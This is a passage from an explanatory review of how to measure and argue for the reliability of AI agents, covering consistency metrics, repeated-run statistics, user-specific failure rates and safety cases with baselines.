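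People also phrase the same request in many ways, and even identical wording can produce different results. The frozen network in an aircraft always gives the same output for the same input, but language models usually generate text partly at random. Even when developers turn this randomness off, rounding errors and the load on the supplier's servers can change an answer.

The customer may not control the model either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. A hospital that tests an agent in March may be using a different model in April, and Google's retraining experiments suggest that the new model could behave differently even if it got the same test score.

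### Shaw's case for choosing the confidence each use needs

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) argues that the profession still thinks it could reason its way to correct software if it had enough information. Generative AI makes predictions from patterns in data, so any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. Shaw cites Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model, whose stages depend on precise specifications and rigorous checks.

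Specifications also have weaknesses, because they leave out knowledge that people never write down. Shaw retells a case in which a computer running a chemical reactor was instructed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to mean settings such as the valve's position, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Checking the program against the programmers' reading of the instruction would have found nothing wrong. Shaw is concerned that using a language model to turn a plain-English request directly into a program skips the step where someone could catch such a misunderstanding.

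Shaw's alternative is "sufficient correctness". For each use, designers decide which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs, then choose the most cost-effective set of methods that provides it. More confidence is required when a failure could do more harm and when the system is more automated, since people are less likely to notice a problem in a highly automated system. By this reasoning, having a supervisor read the drafts might be enough for an agent that writes shift reports at a chemical plant, but an agent that can open valves would need much stronger evidence.

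Designers would record the evidence in a "credential", a list whose entries each give a property, its value, how credible that value is and where it came from. For example, a credential could list a response-time requirement of 10 milliseconds, a benchmark result of 8 ± 2 milliseconds and a less credible field observation of 9 ± 5 milliseconds. The same list can include proofs, statistical estimates and expert judgements.

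Designers cannot yet use the scheme to judge which methods are good enough. Shaw says that software engineers lack consistent descriptions of what each method costs, covers and establishes, and calls for a "field guide" to supply them. Shaw also calls the statistical basis of machine learning unsound, which is fair if the standard is logical proof. But a measured error rate with a confidence interval is a sound claim about the population that the test inputs represent. For a general-purpose agent, defining that population is the harder problem.

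### Measuring an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked for properties that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car safety and industrial process control, rather than waiting for agreed definitions. They found four and devised twelve measures for them.

| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; cost and time |
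| Robustness: it keeps working when conditions change | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats and reworded requests, each as a share of ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability: its stated confidence indicates whether it succeeded | Agreement between confidence and success rate; ability to rank successes above failures; a score combining both |
| Safety: its failures do limited harm | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations |

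For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy. An operator can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but cannot do this if the failures vary from run to run. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic actions.

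The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest. The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Its 50 airline tasks included 24 with errors, so the researchers used the other 26. They ran every task five times, then tested the agents with reworded requests, faulty tools and altered data formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

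Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so these ranges alone cannot show which improved faster. Robustness also had little room to rise, since every agent scored at least 0.84.

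The consistency scores show a lag more clearly. The most accurate agent succeeded almost five times as often as the least accurate, but scored only 0.77 for consistency against 0.72. The least accurate agent had a higher outcome consistency (0.80) than ten of the others, presumably because it failed the same tasks every time. Predictability improved more. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it was no better at separating wrong answers from right ones. Most agents performed well when tools were faulty, but some did worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

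Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged these violations and may have made errors. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Neither set of tasks involves patients, vehicles or machinery, so the scores are evidence about how agents behave in general but cannot serve as failure rates for safety-critical use.

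The measures can still be turned into requirements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing begins and keeping the results separate, so that an agent's excellent robustness cannot make up for a poor record of following rules.

### Five runs in a row

Suppose a hospital's agent books follow-up scans and succeeds on 90% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that five in a row succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An agent that seems reliable on a single run would therefore fail at least once in about two out of five such series.

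That calculation assumes that each run fails independently, but failures often have a persistent cause. For example, the agent may misread one clinic's calendar and fail every time it books there. The next table compares three agents that each succeed on 90% of runs overall. It gives the chances for each agent when the hospital picks a booking at random and the agent attempts it five times.

| Source of the 90% | All five succeed | All five fail |
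|---|---|---|
| Every booking succeeds 90% of the time | 59% | 0.001% |
| 80% of bookings always succeed; 20% succeed half the time | 81% | 0.6% |
| 90% of bookings always succeed; 10% always fail | 90% | 10% |

The chance of five successes is the average of p⁵ over the bookings, where p is the success rate for each one. This is never lower than the fifth power of the average p, so persistent causes make unbroken runs of success more common. They also make repeated failure far more common. A hospital that assumed independence would expect all five attempts to fail on one booking in 100,000, but with the third agent they all fail on one in ten. Retrying doesn't help that agent because it fails on the same bookings each time. Separately written programs likewise give less protection than expected if they fail on the same inputs.

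The 59% figure is correct for five different bookings drawn independently from the hospital's whole mix. It is wrong again if the five share a cause of failure. If they are all for the clinic with the misread calendar, none will succeed. A faulty update from the supplier could also make every booking that day fail.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 14 models 507 simulated business tasks, including travel bookings and car-insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times with each model. A program checked whether the agent had left the right records in the database. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, it would have completed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of the tasks. It did so on 47.5%, and succeeded on 36% of runs on the other tasks.

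Kimi-K3, a model with downloadable weights, succeeded on 57.4% of runs but completed all 20 runs on only 17.6% of the tasks. The gap between the two models is much wider on this measure than on the average success rate. Restricting Claude Opus 5 to the kinds of task it always completed would not ensure high reliability, because 20 successes in 20 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate on that task is below about 14%. An operator also cannot rely on the agent to report its failures, because many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database.

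Other tests have found persistent failures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents attempted each multi-stage analytical task three times. In one category, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right.

Shared causes also limit what testers can learn from repeated runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, calculate the variance of an average success rate measured on M tasks with N runs each. It is

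(τ² + s²/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and s² is the average variance of a single run within a task. Extra runs reduce only the second term, so beyond a certain point the tester needs more tasks.

Twenty runs of Claude Opus 5 on each of 507 tasks make 10,140 runs. If all the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 0.9 percentage points. The standard error that Li and colleagues report allows for differences between tasks and gives a margin of 3.7 points, so the 10,140 runs give about as much precision as 610 independent ones. More repetitions also can't correct for a set of tasks that doesn't resemble the customer's work.

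### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, includes the user's work in the definition of reliability. A program's failure rate depends on each user's operational profile, and users may disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao therefore proposes assessing a language-model service for specified users and conditions of use.

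The paper, published in November 2026, compares five estimation problems and reports no new experiment. The problems concern a coin toss, safety software, image classifiers, self-driving vehicles and a language-model service. For each, Zhao lists ten matters that an assessor must settle, such as the unit of use, the judge of success and the dependence between tests. Zhao derives six research tasks from the comparison.

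The paper cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A benchmark of hard tasks can therefore find many faults without measuring how often a customer will encounter them.

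*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks were like the first test and 10% were like the second, GPT-4o would succeed on about 87% of them. With those proportions reversed, it would succeed on about 59%. Both mixes are invented, as are the ones in the paper.

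Li and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same overall success rate, 66.5% and 65.4%. On travel bookings, however, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 50% of runs and GPT-5.4 on 68%, a difference too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 was ahead on retail tasks, by 81% to 76%, but that difference could be due to chance. If these rates are right, a company that does only these two kinds of work would get more successful runs from GPT-5.4 when bookings make up more than about a fifth of the work.

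Even a correct mix of tasks leaves out how people word them. If P(d) is the share of a user's requests that are for task d, K(x|d) is how often the user phrases that task as x, and F(x) is the chance that the service fails on x, then the user's failure rate is

Σ P(d) Σ K(x|d) F(x),

with the first sum over tasks and the second over phrasings. This is the weighted sum that Dong and colleagues used for image classifiers, with a second layer for wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older and fairly small model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That is an extreme gap, and its effect on a real user depends on how often the user chooses the bad format.

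In Zhao's example of an acceptance decision, a company has a service that answers customers' billing questions. It accepts a version only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence is insufficient to accept the version. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give those figures. With 25 failures in 1,400 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper limit would fall just below 2.5% and the version would pass.

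Few customers can collect 1,400 representative conversations and have them graded reliably, and they may need a new test if the model or its instructions change. Zhao suggests combining data from similar groups of users and monitoring the service between full assessments. The billing service can only give advice. For an agent that acts, the assessor would also have to model its tools, permissions and side effects. Zhao leaves a full method for agents to future research.

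### Safety cases and the problem with baselines

The emergency brake SMIRK had a safety case for one detector on one kind of road. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to work out how a safety case could cover a general-purpose model whose abilities its developers partly discover after training. They propose reusable templates that link each claim to an argument and to evidence, and sort the claims into three types:

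- The system is safe, either outright or in comparison with another system.
- It is safe within stated limits, such as text-only requests from authorised employees.
- It is safe because it cannot do something, such as send commands directly to industrial equipment.

Claims of the third type are often the easiest to support, because conventional software can enforce the restriction. An engineer can test that an equipment controller rejects every command from the agent without having to predict what anyone will type. In the hybrid version of ACAS Xu, ordinary code likewise decided when to use the network. But restricting the agent makes it less useful, and a plant operator can still follow its bad advice.

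The proposal includes patterns for four recurring problems: newly discovered behaviour, comparison when the right answer is unknown, continual updates and numerical risk limits. Each safety case must name the events that require the team to recheck its evidence, such as a new model version or access to a new tool. The scheme has been applied to a government system for evaluating tenders, but it has not had a comparable trial in medicine or transport.

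In many safety cases for AI, the argument is that a system is no worse than a baseline, such as its previous version. Lee and colleagues found that people making this argument often don't say whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe, or how large a difference would matter. Suppose a hospital's old triage assistant missed 8% of emergencies and its replacement misses 7%. The replacement passes the comparison but fails a requirement to miss at most 1%. When each version is compared only with the one before it, small declines can also add up unnoticed, as can happen with updates to medical devices.

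Arguments from similarity are weaker still. In one of the paper's examples, a team infers that a new diagnostic tool is safe because hospitals have used a tool with the same model design for two years and only the interface differs. But an interface can change the outcome, as muting sepsis alerts did in the simulation.

A baseline is more convincing when its failure rate has been measured and society already tolerates that rate, as with the existing railways that French law uses as a standard for new ones. For many uses of agents, nobody has established a tolerable failure rate, but comparing an agent with current practice at least indicates whether switching to it would make things worse. Lee and colleagues therefore keep comparisons in their templates but require the team to name the baseline and set a threshold. They also ask for evidence from actual use. At most a tenth of the studies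 they reviewed had linked such evidence to their safety claims.
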